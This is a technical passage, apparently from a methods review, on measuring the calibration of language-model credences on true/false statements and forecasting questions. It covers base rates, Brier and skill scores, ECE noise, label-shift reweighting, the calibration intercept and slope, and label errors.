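Li, Li and Cong (2026) compare models with the base rate in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They sampled 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and gave six models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of each question. About half the questions resolved after June 2025. On those, always answering with the observed share of "yes" outcomes gives a Brier score of about 0.216. If "no" was the more common outcome, as it usually is, then roughly 32% of these questions resolved "yes".

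| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 | −0.08 |

All six models would seem to have some forecasting ability if compared with a score of 0.25. But Qwen2.5 7B did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5 32B (0.200 to 0.220) includes that forecast's score. The Claude models did slightly better than the constant forecast. Some of their advantage may come from memory, because the training data of Sonnet 4.6 ran until January 2026, and that of two other Claude models ended shortly after June 2025.

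The study also reports the three Murphy terms for Claude Opus. On the later questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The larger problem is that the model's probabilities only weakly separate events that happen from events that don't, and recalibration would not fix that.

Opus had a worse Brier score on questions that resolved before 2025 than on later ones (0.207 against 0.193), even though its training data could have covered many of the earlier questions. Most of this difference comes from the mix of outcomes. The uncertainty term was higher on the earlier questions, at 0.233, and Opus's skill was about 0.11 on those questions and 0.10 on the later ones.

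#### Baselines that move with the model

When models judge their own answers, the base rate is each model's accuracy, so the baseline differs between models. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to write factual texts and attach a confidence to each claim. On biographies, training raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, which lowered the baseline from 0.248 to 0.225. The Brier score rose from 0.239 to 0.268, so the model went from slightly better than its baseline to clearly worse. Its skill fell from 0.04 to −0.19, a larger decline than the Brier scores alone suggest. Liu and Wang report better calibration on another test, but the figure they cite for it in their summary is AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

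A baseline doesn't make sets fully comparable, either. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) simulated patients with known risks. Exactly correct risks for smoking got a Brier score of 0.168, while risks for osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high got a better 0.064, because osteoporosis was much rarer. In another simulation, with half the outcomes positive and most risks near 50%, exactly correct forecasts improved on the base rate by only 0.022. Low skill on forecasting questions may therefore mean that the events are hard to predict. This explanation is weaker for settled facts, because someone who knew them all would get a perfect Brier score of zero.

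### Mixed base rates

Averaging over questions with different base rates can reverse a ranking. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 50 questions are coin tosses with a base rate of 50%, and another 50 concern rare events with a base rate of 5%. Answering with the base rate scores 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events.

| | Coin-toss questions | Rare events | Average Brier score |
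|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Forecaster B | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Forecaster A predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, while forecaster B is somewhat good at the coin tosses but knows nothing about the rare events. B has the better average score, because even perfect forecasts of the rare events can improve the score by at most 0.0475 per question. But if the evaluator calculates the skill score for each kind of question and averages the two, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.2.

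Neither ranking is wrong. The Brier score counts errors of the same size equally, which is reasonable if they matter equally on all questions, but predicting a rare disaster may matter far more than predicting a coin toss. The log score gives rare events more weight. If B is calibrated and gets its Brier score of 0.15 by answering 0.82 or 0.18 to each coin-toss question, A and B are nearly tied on the log score, at 0.347 and 0.338.

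Mixing also distorts the baseline. Over all 100 questions the base rate is 27.5%, so the constant answer scores 0.199. Someone who knew only which kind each question was, and answered 0.5 or 0.05 accordingly, would score 0.149 and have a skill of 0.25. A set that covers several subjects therefore needs a baseline for each. The Polymarket baseline pools nine subjects, so part of the Claude models' advantage may be knowledge of which subjects have questions that usually resolve "no".

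### Sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite set. Suppose it answers 200 statements with credences close to 0.5, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 20. On average ten statements in each bin are true, but the actual number typically differs from ten by about 1.8, a gap of 0.09 between the fraction of true statements and the credence. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and the expected ECE is also about 0.09.

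The noise is smaller when credences are extreme. With the same 200 statements and ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.05 for credences near 0.1 and about 0.03 for credences near 0.02. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* gives a formula for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model with n statements in K equally filled bins, the expected value of this squared version is close to K/n times the average of p(1 − p) when n is much larger than K.

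The noise in ECE depends on how extreme the credences are, which matters when comparing sets of statements. On 200 statements, a calibrated model would average an ECE above 0.07 if its credences are near 0.5, but below 0.035 if they are near 0.02. Credences tend to be more extreme on an unbalanced set, at least if the model has adjusted to the base rate. The ECE then contains less noise than on a balanced set of the same size, so a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Using four times as many statements roughly halves the noise.

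#### Redrawing the labels

An evaluator can estimate the noise for any particular set by redrawing the labels from the model's own probabilities:

1. Keep the model's credences as they are.
2. Give each statement a new random label, which is "true" with probability equal to its credence.
3. Calculate the ECE with these labels, using the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and find the share of results that are at least as large as the real ECE.

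Each new label is true with probability equal to its credence, so the results show what ECE a perfectly calibrated model with the same credences would get. Lane describes a more general method, consistency resampling, which also resamples the credences and draws the labels from an estimated calibration curve. Ordinary bootstrapping, which resamples statements together with their real labels, shows how much the ECE varies from sample to sample but doesn't remove the upward bias.

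The ten statements from the first example, five with a credence of 0.2 and five with 0.8, have an ECE of 0.2. Redrawn labels would give an average ECE of 0.13, and 40% of the redraws would reach 0.2 or more, so the ECE of these ten statements is no evidence of miscalibration. For the two-answer model on 1,000 statements with 20% true, redrawn labels would give an average ECE of 0.014, far below the real ECE of 0.192.

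A small share at the final step means that the credences don't fit the labels, but it doesn't show why. The test will reject credences for a base-rate artifact as surely as for overconfidence. Redrawing also treats the statements as independent, so it misjudges the noise whenever outcomes are linked. For example, it would give several popes in some draws and none in others. As Lane notes, with a big enough sample the test will reject almost any real model, so the size of the error still matters. A simple summary gives the ECE next to the average ECE from redrawn labels.

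The Brier score is noisy too, although its average isn't biased in this way. In Hoessly's simulations with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, forecasts equal to the true risks averaged 0.167, but 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190 with 300 cases, and between 0.154 and 0.179 with 1,000. When all the risks were below 20%, such forecasts scored worse than forecasting the base rate for every case in about 6% of samples of 300.

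Comparing two models on the same statements removes much of this noise, because the easy and hard items are the same for both. On the Polymarket questions, the separate 95% intervals for Opus 4.1 and 4.6 overlapped widely (0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203), but the paired comparison showed that Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017.

### Bins and binless measures

Using more bins leaves fewer statements in each, and the added noise raises the ECE. For the calibrated model with 200 credences near 0.5, the expected ECE is 0.03 with one bin, 0.09 with ten and 0.12 with twenty. With too few bins, the ECE can be too low because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the total bias for bins of equal width and bins with equal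 numbers of cases, and finds the number of bins that minimises those limits.

The number of bins can change a study's conclusion. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), whether more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins, since the bias from extra bins varies with accuracy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples. Those are the cases where a small error matters most. The paper also tested a method that picks the number of bins from the data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the best number was four or fewer, but the method didn't reliably choose so few.

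A perfectly calibrated model has a true error of zero, so any estimate that is always positive is biased for such a model. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses an estimate of the squared error that can be negative and has an expected value of zero under perfect calibration. It also provides a confidence interval, which is more informative than the ECE alone.

Lane describes two families of measures that avoid bins. One fits a smooth curve to the labels and measures its distance from perfect calibration, but the evaluator has to choose how smooth the curve should be. The other sorts the statements by credence and keeps a running total of the differences between labels and credences. The largest running total, divided by the number of statements, measures miscalibration without any tuning, but it can understate errors that change direction. For example,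 if a model answers 0.1 and 0.9 equally often, and 20% and 80% of those statements are true, the ECE is 0.1 but the largest running total is only 0.05 after dividing. Both families still give positive values for a calibrated model on a finite set of statements, so the redrawn-label test is useful for them too.

Spiegelhalter's z, a test that also needs no bins, can miss miscalibration when the labels are unbalanced. In effect it compares the Brier score with the value expected if the credences are calibrated, which is the average of p(1 − p). For the two-answer model this average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its actual Brier score is also 0.16 at every base rate. The statistic is therefore zero on the set with 20% true statements, even though the ECE there is 0.192.

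### Class-weighted scores

When one label is rare, some researchers calculate separate Brier scores for true and false statements, α and β, and average them. This balanced Brier score, (α + β)/2, prevents the common label from dominating. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* uses the sum, which gives the same ranking. On the set with 10% true statements, weighting the labels equally moves the unshifted two-answer model from last place to first.

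| Credences | Error on true statements (α) | Error on false statements (β) | Ordinary Brier score | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.41 |
| Two-answer model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.16 |
| Two-answer model, shifted | 0.573 | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.296 |

The shifted credences are right for this set, but their balanced Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would get. This is because, assuming label shift, the balanced Brier score is the Brier score the same credences would get on a balanced set, and the unshifted credences are the ones that suit such a set.

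Prati and Johari prove that class weights make the score independent of the base rate only if they are inversely proportional to the frequency of each label, and that the score is then generally no longer proper. The best answer under any pair of weights is easy to work out. If a statement has probability p of being true, and errors on true and false statements have weights w₁ and w₀, the credence q with the lowest expected score satisfies

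q/(1 − q) = (w₁/w₀) × p/(1 − p)

The weights apply the log-odds shift in reverse. If 10% of the statements are true, each true statement has 9 times the weight of a false one, so a model that assigns a statement a 0.308 probability of being true gets its best expected score by reporting 0.8.

In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), the ranking of two models also depends on the score. In simulated data with 13% positive cases, an ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.09 and a balanced Brier score of 0.28. A version that gave the rare class extra weight scored 0.18 and 0.17 respectively. The paper recommends the balanced score and concludes that the weighted model is much better. The weighted model is better for a population in which half the cases are positive, but the ordinary model is better for estimating probabilities in the population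 the data represent.

*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) criticises the separate scores for similar reasons. Methods that rebalanced the training data had lower (better) Brier scores on the rare class, but mostly because they overestimated its probability. A model that gave every case a probability of 1 would have a perfect score on that class. The method with the worse rare-class score was well calibrated on 21 of 36 datasets.

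Prati and Johari suggest summarizing calibration with α and β, which don't depend on the base rate. But the two numbers don't measure calibration alone. The two-answer model has α = β = 0.16 at every base rate, yet it is perfectly calibrated only on a balanced set. α and β are better used to compute the Brier score at any base rate under label shift.

Flores and colleagues instead adjust the credences to the target base rate before scoring them. Three scores are easy to confuse. The ordinary Brier score measures how good the credences are on the statements tested. Reweighting the statements without changing the credences measures how good the credences would be at another base rate if the user took them at face value. Reweighting the statements and also shifting the credences measures how good they would be if the user knew the new base rate and corrected for it. Reweighting a balanced set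 to 10% true statements gives the two-answer model a score of 0.16 with its original credences and 0.075 with shifted ones.

### What to report

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. For true/false statements with unbalanced labels, a report should also include the base rate, its baseline score, the AUROC and the ECE expected from redrawn labels. The log score should be read with caution if some labels may be wrong. In a set of 200 statements, one labelled true but given a credence of 0.001 adds 0.035 to the average log score, but only 0.005 to the Brier score.

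| Score | Effect of a new base rate, under label shift | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Usually changes | Zero for a constant answer equal to the base rate; positive for a calibrated model on a small set |
| Confidence ECE | Can change or stay at zero | Errors on "true" and "false" answers can cancel |
| Brier score | Changes unless α = β | The same score can hide very different calibration |
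| Brier skill score | Changes | Can be negative for an informative model that has no way to know the base rate |
| Log score | Usually changes | One confident error or wrong label can dominate it |
| AUROC | None | Any miscalibration that keeps the ranking |
| Accuracy | Changes unless the model is equally accurate on true and false statements | How far each credence is from 0.5 |
| Balanced Brier score | None | Whether credences fit the actual base rate |
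| Spiegelhalter's z | Usually changes | Errors that leave the Brier score at the value the credences predict |

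## Telling a base-rate artifact from real miscalibration

An ECE of 0.19 on a set with 20% true statements could mean that the model uses evidence badly or only that the set has an unfamiliar base rate. Comparing three models with the same information shows that the score alone can't distinguish these explanations. Each model correctly classifies 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones, and the models differ only in the probabilities they assign to the two classifications.

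| Model | Answers | ECE, 50% true | ECE, 20% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer model | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Overconfident model | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Yes-biased model | 0.903 or 0.368 | 0.136 | 0.340 |

On the unbalanced set, the overconfident model scores better on calibration than the two-answer model, although it exaggerates the same evidence. It answers 0.05 to 68% of the statements, and 5.9% of those are true, so most of its answers are close to the actual rate. Its exaggeration happens to move the low answers in the direction that the lower base rate requires. It answers 0.95 to the other 32%, and only half of those are true. The Brier score correctly favors the two-answer model, with 0.16 against 0.18 for the overconfident one at both base rates, but it doesn't show what is wrong with either model.

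### Reweighting true and false statements

The quickest test is to recompute the score as if the set had a different base rate. To change the base rate from π to π′, Flores and colleagues weight each true statement by π′/π and each false statement by (1 − π′)/(1 − π). If the base rate changes from 20% to 50% true, each true statement counts 2.5 times and each false one 0.625 times. The two-answer model's ECE then falls from 0.192 to zero and the yes-biased model's falls from 0.340 to 0.136, while the overconfident model's stays at 0.150.

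An evaluator who doesn't know which base rate suits a model's answers can recompute ECE across the whole range of base rates. The two-answer model's ECE falls to zero when 50% of the statements are true. The overconfident model's ECE is exactly 0.150 at every base rate from about 17% to 83%, and higher outside that range. If a model's ECE stays well above the sampling noise at every base rate, the base rate can't be the only cause.

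A calibration error that reaches zero under reweighting is less conclusive than one that doesn't. The yes-biased model's error reaches zero when 70% of the statements are true, so reweighting can't distinguish its preference for a word from a belief that most statements are true.

To compare models fairly on the set with 20% true statements, the evaluator can leave the labels alone and apply the log-odds shift to the credences. Shifting all three models' credences from a 50% base rate to a 20% one gives ECEs of 0 for the two-answer model, 0.136 for the overconfident one and 0.111 for the yes-biased one. The two-answer model then correctly ranks first.

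### The calibration intercept and slope

Reweighting shows whether the base rate could explain a gap. Fitting a line in log-odds also shows what kind of error remains:

logit P(true) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the credence, a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. The evaluator fits a and b by logistic regression, with the labels as the outcome and the log-odds of the credences as the predictor. Medical statisticians use the same two numbers to check risk models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues explain in *Calibration* (2019) that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. An intercept below 0 means the predictions are too high overall, and an intercept above 0 means they are too low.

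For a model with only two answers, the line passes through two points. On the set with 20% true statements, the overconfident model's answers have log-odds of 2.944 and −2.944. The observed shares of true statements for those answers are 50% and 5.9%, which have log-odds of 0 and −2.773. The slope is therefore 2.773/5.889 = 0.47, and the intercept is halfway between the two observed log-odds, at −1.39.

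| Model | Slope | Intercept, 50% true | Intercept, 20% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer model | 1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Overconfident model | 0.47 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Yes-biased model | 1 | −0.85 | −2.23 |

The change in base rate lowers every intercept by 1.386 but does not change the slopes, because under label shift it adds the same constant to the log-odds of truth at every credence. The slope is therefore the better measure of overconfidence when sets have different base rates. The intercept shifts with response bias as well as with the base rate.

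An experiment with people shows how to interpret the slope when the base rate is known. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer, knowing that half of them did. The group that later saw an AI system's cautious probabilities started with an average slope of 0.29 and an average intercept of 0.13. At those values, an answer of 0.9 corresponds to a true frequency of about 68%. After practice with the AI's probabilities, the group's slope rose to 0.55 on a test without the AI. The intercept was small throughout, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence.

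#### Two versions of the intercept

Many medical papers instead fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines the intercept this way, as a measure of whether predictions are too high or too low on average. For the overconfident model on the set with 20% true statements, this intercept is −2.47 instead of −1.39. An evaluator who took −2.47 as the base-rate effect would overstate it by more than one unit of log-odds, because this intercept also includes part of the effect of overconfidence. Separating the base-rate effect from overconfidence requires estimating a and b in the same fit.

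The fit also has to use the credence that the statement is true, not the confidence in the preferred answer. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fits the same two parameters for 45 public language models, but to the probability of each model's most likely next token, which is sensible when there are thousands of possible tokens. On true/false statements, this would hide the artifact, just as confidence ECE does. The paper also fits the parameters on half of the texts and scores them on the other half, then swaps the halves, which is useful because it keeps the recalibrated score from benefiting from fitting noise.

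*Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the fit to more than two categories and notes that it allows a formal test. With two categories, the test checks whether the data are compatible with a = 0 and b = 1. Like the test with redrawn labels, it can detect a problem but can't identify the cause.

#### Comparing the intercept with the expected shift

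An evaluator who knows the base rate at which a model was calibrated can use the log-odds shift to predict the intercept, then compare it with the measured one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that was developed on data from patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Label shift alone would make the model's predictions too low in Innsbruck and give an intercept of about +0.56. The actual intercept was −1.04, with a slope of 0.63. The higher base rate can't explain predictions that were too high, so something else must have more than offset its effect.

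### Splitting the intercept with denials

The yes-biased model's intercept of −2.23 on the unbalanced set is the sum of two effects, one from the base rate and one from the model's preference for "yes". Separating them requires testing the model on denials as well as statements, because a denial reverses the base rate but not the preference.

Let e be the evidence the model has about a statement, expressed as a log-likelihood ratio. On a set with base rate π, the log-odds that the statement is true are

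e + logit(π)

Suppose the model exaggerates or understates by a factor k, behaves as if the base rate had log-odds m, and has a pull r toward "yes". The log-odds of its credence, L, are then

L = k(e + m) + r

Solving the second equation for e and substituting it into the first gives the calibration line for statements, with slope b = 1/k:

logit P(true) = bL + [logit(π) − m] − br

For the denial, the evidence and both base rates change sign, and the pull stays the same:

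logit P(true) = bL − [logit(π) − m] − br

Each intercept is the sum of the terms after bL. The average of the two intercepts is −br, which reflects only response bias. Subtracting the intercept for denials from the intercept for statements and halving the result gives logit(π) − m, the gap between the set's base rate and the base rate that the model's answers fit.

On the set with 20% true statements, 80% of the denials are true. The yes-biased model assigns a probability of 0.903 to 680 denials, of which 94% are true, and 0.368 to the other 320, of which half are true. In log-odds, the model's probabilities are 2.234 and −0.539, and the observed frequencies are 2.773 and 0, so the slope is again 1 and the intercept is +0.54.

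| Model, 20% true | Intercept for statements | Intercept for denials | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer model | −1.39 | +1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Overconfident model | −1.39 | +1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Yes-biased model | −2.23 | +0.54 | −0.85 | −1.39 |
| Informed model | −2.23 | +2.23 | 0 | −2.23 |

The informed model has no pull but assumes that 70% of statements are true. It has the same intercept on statements as the yes-biased model, −2.23, but its error comes entirely from the base rate. For the yes-biased model, only −1.39 of the intercept comes from the base rate. The other −0.85 is response bias, which is negative because the correction has to undo a pull toward "yes". The pull itself is the response-bias term with its sign reversed, divided by the slope if the slope isn't 1.

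We can also use half the difference to find the base rate that a model's answers fit. Subtracting it from the log-odds of 20% (−1.386) gives log-odds of 0 for the first three models, which is a base rate of 50%, and 0.847 for the informed one, which is 70%.

In practice, one regression is enough. The evaluator codes each statement as +1 and each denial as −1, then fits a common slope, a constant and a coefficient for this code. The constant is half the sum of the statement and denial intercepts, and the coefficient is half the statement intercept minus half the denial intercept. Leaving the code out would hide the base-rate effect.

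#### When the split is valid

The split assumes that the denial is true exactly when the statement is false, that the model has the same evidence about both, and that the pull toward "yes" is equally strong in both questions. Interpreting half the difference as a base-rate effect also requires assuming label shift, because half the difference also includes any other constant error that changes sign with the denial.

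Comparing the slopes for statements and denials is a partial check that some models would clearly fail. *Represented but misread* tests several small open models on plain and negated geographic statements, such as the negated "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Before instruction tuning, one of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, ranked the plain statements almost perfectly but tended to give higher credences to false negated statements than to true ones. Its slope for denials would be negative, and averaging the two intercepts would be meaningless. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked the negated statements perfectly.

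The pull can differ between a statement and its denial even when the slopes are equal. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measures yes/no bias in several languages by comparing two wordings of the same judgment. Under the plain question, every combination of model and language leaned toward "no". When the judgment contained a negation, the bias changed sign in 19 of 48 cases. If the pull differs between the two questions, the split would misattribute the part that differs. For example, a pull of +0.4 on statements and −0.4 on denials looks exactly like a base-rate effect. The best protection is to ask about affirmative statements and their denials in more than one wording, since a real base-rate effect shouldn't depend on the wording.

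#### Stating the base rate instead

For models that misread denials, an alternative may be to state the true base rate in the prompt. If a model uses this information correctly, m = logit(π), and any remaining intercept is response bias. An evaluator can test whether it does by stating a base rate of 20% in one run and 80% in another. If the model uses the stated rate correctly, the log-odds of every credence should be 2.77 higher in the second run.

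*Represented but misread* reports this experiment on a different task, judging whether German texts were written by AI. Before post-training, six models moved by only 6 to 51% of the expected amount. After post-training, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the expected amount. The response also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the prompt named the share of human texts first instead of the share of AI texts.

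Some of the excess may be general overconfidence. The overconfident model in the example exaggerates all log-odds by a factor of 2.12, so its log-odds would move by 5.9 even if it weighted the base rate and the evidence consistently. The post-trained models' log-odds were also much more spread out across texts. Relative to that spread, the response to the stated base rate still grew in most models, but for OLMo 2 whether it grew depended on the wording. A stated base rate is therefore too unreliable to replace the denials.

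### What can distort the fit

A large set can still have too few statements of one class to estimate the slope precisely. With 1,000 statements, of which 200 are true, the standard error of the two-answer model's slope is 0.07. With only 20 true statements among 1,000, it is about 0.20, so the estimated slope could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 when the real slope is 1. Reweighting is also imprecise when one class is this small. Going from 2% to 50% true makes each of the 20 true statements count 25 times, which leaves the weighted set about as informative as 78 equally weighted statements.

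Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases of each class for a precise calibration curve. In the simulations of *External validation of clinical prediction models*, 100 positive cases often left an interval wider than 0.4 for the average error in log-odds. In log-odds, 0.4 is the difference between a base rate of 50% and one of 60%. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* finds that better discrimination reduces the number of positive cases needed for the calibration slope but raises the number needed for the average error, so no single minimum suits both.

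A small sample can leave the slope uncertain but still show a clear shift in the intercept. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tests a model on 160 women, of whom 23 had the disease. The slope was 0.56, with an interval of 0.11 to 1.09, so the evidence for overconfidence is weak. The intercept was −1.83, with an interval of −2.41 to −1.43. A negative intercept means the predicted risks were too high, although the paper interprets it as meaning they were too low. The reported ECE of 0.341 also suggests they were too high. If the predictions averaged less than the observed rate of 14.7%, an ordinary ECE could be at most 0.294. The intercept is very close to −1.8, the log-odds shift from a balanced set to this one. This may be because training gave both classes equal weight, in which case most of the error is a base-rate artifact.

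Credences near 0 and 1 can dominate the fitted line. A credence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap it, and the cap affects the slope. Li and colleagues limit probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 when they work in log-odds, which keeps the values within ±4.6. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* allows probabilities as close as a millionth to 0 or 1, so log-odds can reach ±13.8. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which fits the same line to prediction-market prices, drops prices below 5 cents or above 95. Dropping them avoids the problem but removes the range in which language models are often overconfident. Fitting the line with two different caps shows whether the result depends on the cap.

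*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* also adds a mild penalty that keeps the parameters from becoming too large. Very small sets need a penalty or something similar. For the ten statements in the first section, the ordinary fit has no finite solution because all five statements with a credence of 0.8 were true. But a standard penalty pulls the slope toward 0 rather than 1, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

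#### Curves that aren't straight

A line always fits exactly when a model gives only two distinct answers, but it may not when the model gives more. Suppose a model answers 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 equally often, and the shares of true statements are 10%, 13%, 87% and 90%. It is overconfident at the extremes and underconfident in the middle. The fitted intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, yet the ECE is 0.11. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good values of both parameters don't guarantee a good calibration curve, and recommend plotting a flexible curve when there is enough data. If the curve bends, the slope also depends on where most of the answers lie, so it can change with the base rate even under label shift.

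#### False statements of a different kind

In the earlier example with 600 plausible falsehoods written by another model, the slope is 0.61 and the intercept is −1.60, whereas label shift would give 1 and −1.39. The model has trouble only with the new falsehoods, but a reader who saw only the fitted line would conclude that it exaggerates evidence in general.

The evaluator can't fit a separate line to the new statements because none of them are true, but can compare the model's credences for the original and new false statements. The model gives 20% of the original ones a credence of 0.8, compared with 50% of the new ones, so the two groups aren't interchangeable and one set of weights can't represent both.

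If the groups also contain true statements, the evaluator can use a weaker assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the share of each label change by a different amount in each group and assumes only that, within a group, cases with the same label look the same as before. Suppose most of the added falsehoods concern chemistry, where the model is weak. False statements in the new set are then harder on average, so the label-shift assumption fails for the set as a whole. It may still hold within each subject, in which case weights calculated separately for each subject would be correct.

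#### Resampling whole pairs

A statement and its denial concern the same fact, so 1,000 pairs don't provide 2,000 independent observations. For the yes-biased model on the set with 20% true statements, treating the two fits as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 for both the response bias and the base-rate effect. If the model's leaning on each denial mirrors its leaning on the statement, the correct standard errors are 0.06 for the response bias and 0.10 for the base-rate effect.

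The remedy is to draw pairs at random with replacement, keeping each statement with its denial, then refit both lines and recalculate both halves. Repeating this a thousand times or more gives an interval for each. Li and colleagues keep pairs together this way. If several statements concern the same fact or come from the same article, the group should stay together.

### Estimating the error at a new base rate

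An evaluator often has labels for an old set but needs the calibration error on a new one. If the new base rate is known and label shift holds, reweighting the old set is enough. Popordanoska and colleagues also use the model's answers to the new, unlabelled statements. For each bin of credences, they estimate

share true in new set = (π′/π) × (share of old set that is in the bin and true) / (share of new set in the bin)

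Suppose half the statements in the old set are true, and 40% of the set consists of true statements to which the two-answer model gave 0.8. If the new base rate is 20%, the first factor is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The model gives 0.8 to 32% of the new statements, so the estimated share of true ones among them is 0.4 × 0.40/0.32 = 0.5. The same calculation for the answer 0.2 gives 0.059. The estimated ECE is then 0.192, which is the correct value.

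If the new base rate is unknown, the evaluator can estimate it from the share of new statements the model calls true and the model's error rates on the old labelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) tests for a change in the base rate by comparing the distributions of a model's outputs on the old and new data. Counting answers also works for the overconfident model, whereas the estimate that Garg and colleagues analyse does not, because it assumes the credences are accurate.

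The precision of the base-rate estimate depends on how well the model separates true statements from false ones. With 1,000 new statements and accurate error rates from the old set, the two-answer model gives the base rate with a standard error of 0.025. A model that leans the right way only 55% of the time gives a standard error of 0.16, which is too large to be useful. An error in the base rate also affects the estimated ECE. For the two-answer model, estimating a base rate of 25% instead of 20% would lower the estimated ECE from 0.192 to 0.160.

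Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimator on image and text classifiers whose test data had different class frequencies from the labelled data. On Amazon reviews, the estimates were much closer to the calibration error on the new data than the old scores were. RoBERTa's error rose from 0.92 to 2.27, and the estimate was 2.02. BERT's rose from 0.29 to 1.25, and the estimate was 1.06. These figures are a version of calibration error that gives large gaps more weight, multiplied by 100. The estimates were least accurate with the smallest samples, and the weights became unreliable with fewer than 20 labelled examples per class. *LaSCal* extends this approach to recalibrate models for the new data without labels from it.

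These experiments mostly changed the class frequencies by resampling, which makes label shift hold by design. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, a more recent method for estimating class frequencies, relies on the same assumption. When the assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. In the example with the plausible falsehoods, the two-answer model gives 0.8 to half of the new statements, just as it did on the balanced set. The method would therefore estimate a base rate of 50% and an ECE of zero, while the real values are 20% and 0.30. Labeling a small sample of the new statements would expose the error. If the evaluator checked 50 of the statements with a credence of 0.8, about 16 would be true, rather than the 40 or so that the estimate implies.

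## Checking the labels: errors, disagreement and automated judges

Checking a sample by hand helps only if the new labels are right. The calculations so far have treated every label as correct. Wrong labels can make a calibrated model look overconfident or hide a model's poor calibration.

### Random errors

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, whatever the statement. Take the statements at one credence, and let q be the share that are really true. Two groups carry the label "true": true statements with correct labels, which make up q(1 − e), and false statements with wrong labels, which make up (1 − q)e. Adding them gives

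observed share = q(1 − 2e) + e

If the label error rate e is 5% and a model correctly gives some statements a credence of 0.98, only 93% of them will be labelled "true". Of the statements it correctly gives a credence of 0.02, 6.8% will be labelled "true". In both cases the model looks overconfident. Random errors pull every observed share towards 50%, so they exaggerate overconfidence and hide underconfidence. On a balanced set, a 5% error rate lowers the two-answer model's calibration slope from 1 to 0.87, even though its credences are exactly right.

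The same rate of label errors distorts results more when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are true and 5% of labels are wrong, an average of 47.5 true statements and 47.5 false ones are labelled true, so half of the items labelled true are false. With these labels, the two-answer model's AUROC falls from 0.8 to 0.65. On a balanced set with the same error rate, it falls only to 0.77. A drop in AUROC between two sets can therefore come from wrong labels, even if label shift holds.

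Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use a more general formula for labels that err more often in one direction. If a is the share of false statements labelled true, b is the share of true statements labelled true, and q is the share of statements that are actually true, then the share labelled true is a + (b − a)q. They point out that collecting more statements generally does not remove this bias.

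### Errors that follow the model's mistakes

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 statements, of which 80 are true, so it is overconfident by 0.15. Five random label errors would typically affect four true statements and one false one, leaving 77 labelled true and raising the measured overconfidence to 0.18. If all five errors affect false statements, 85 are labelled true and the measured overconfidence falls to 0.10, and 15 such errors would reduce it to zero.

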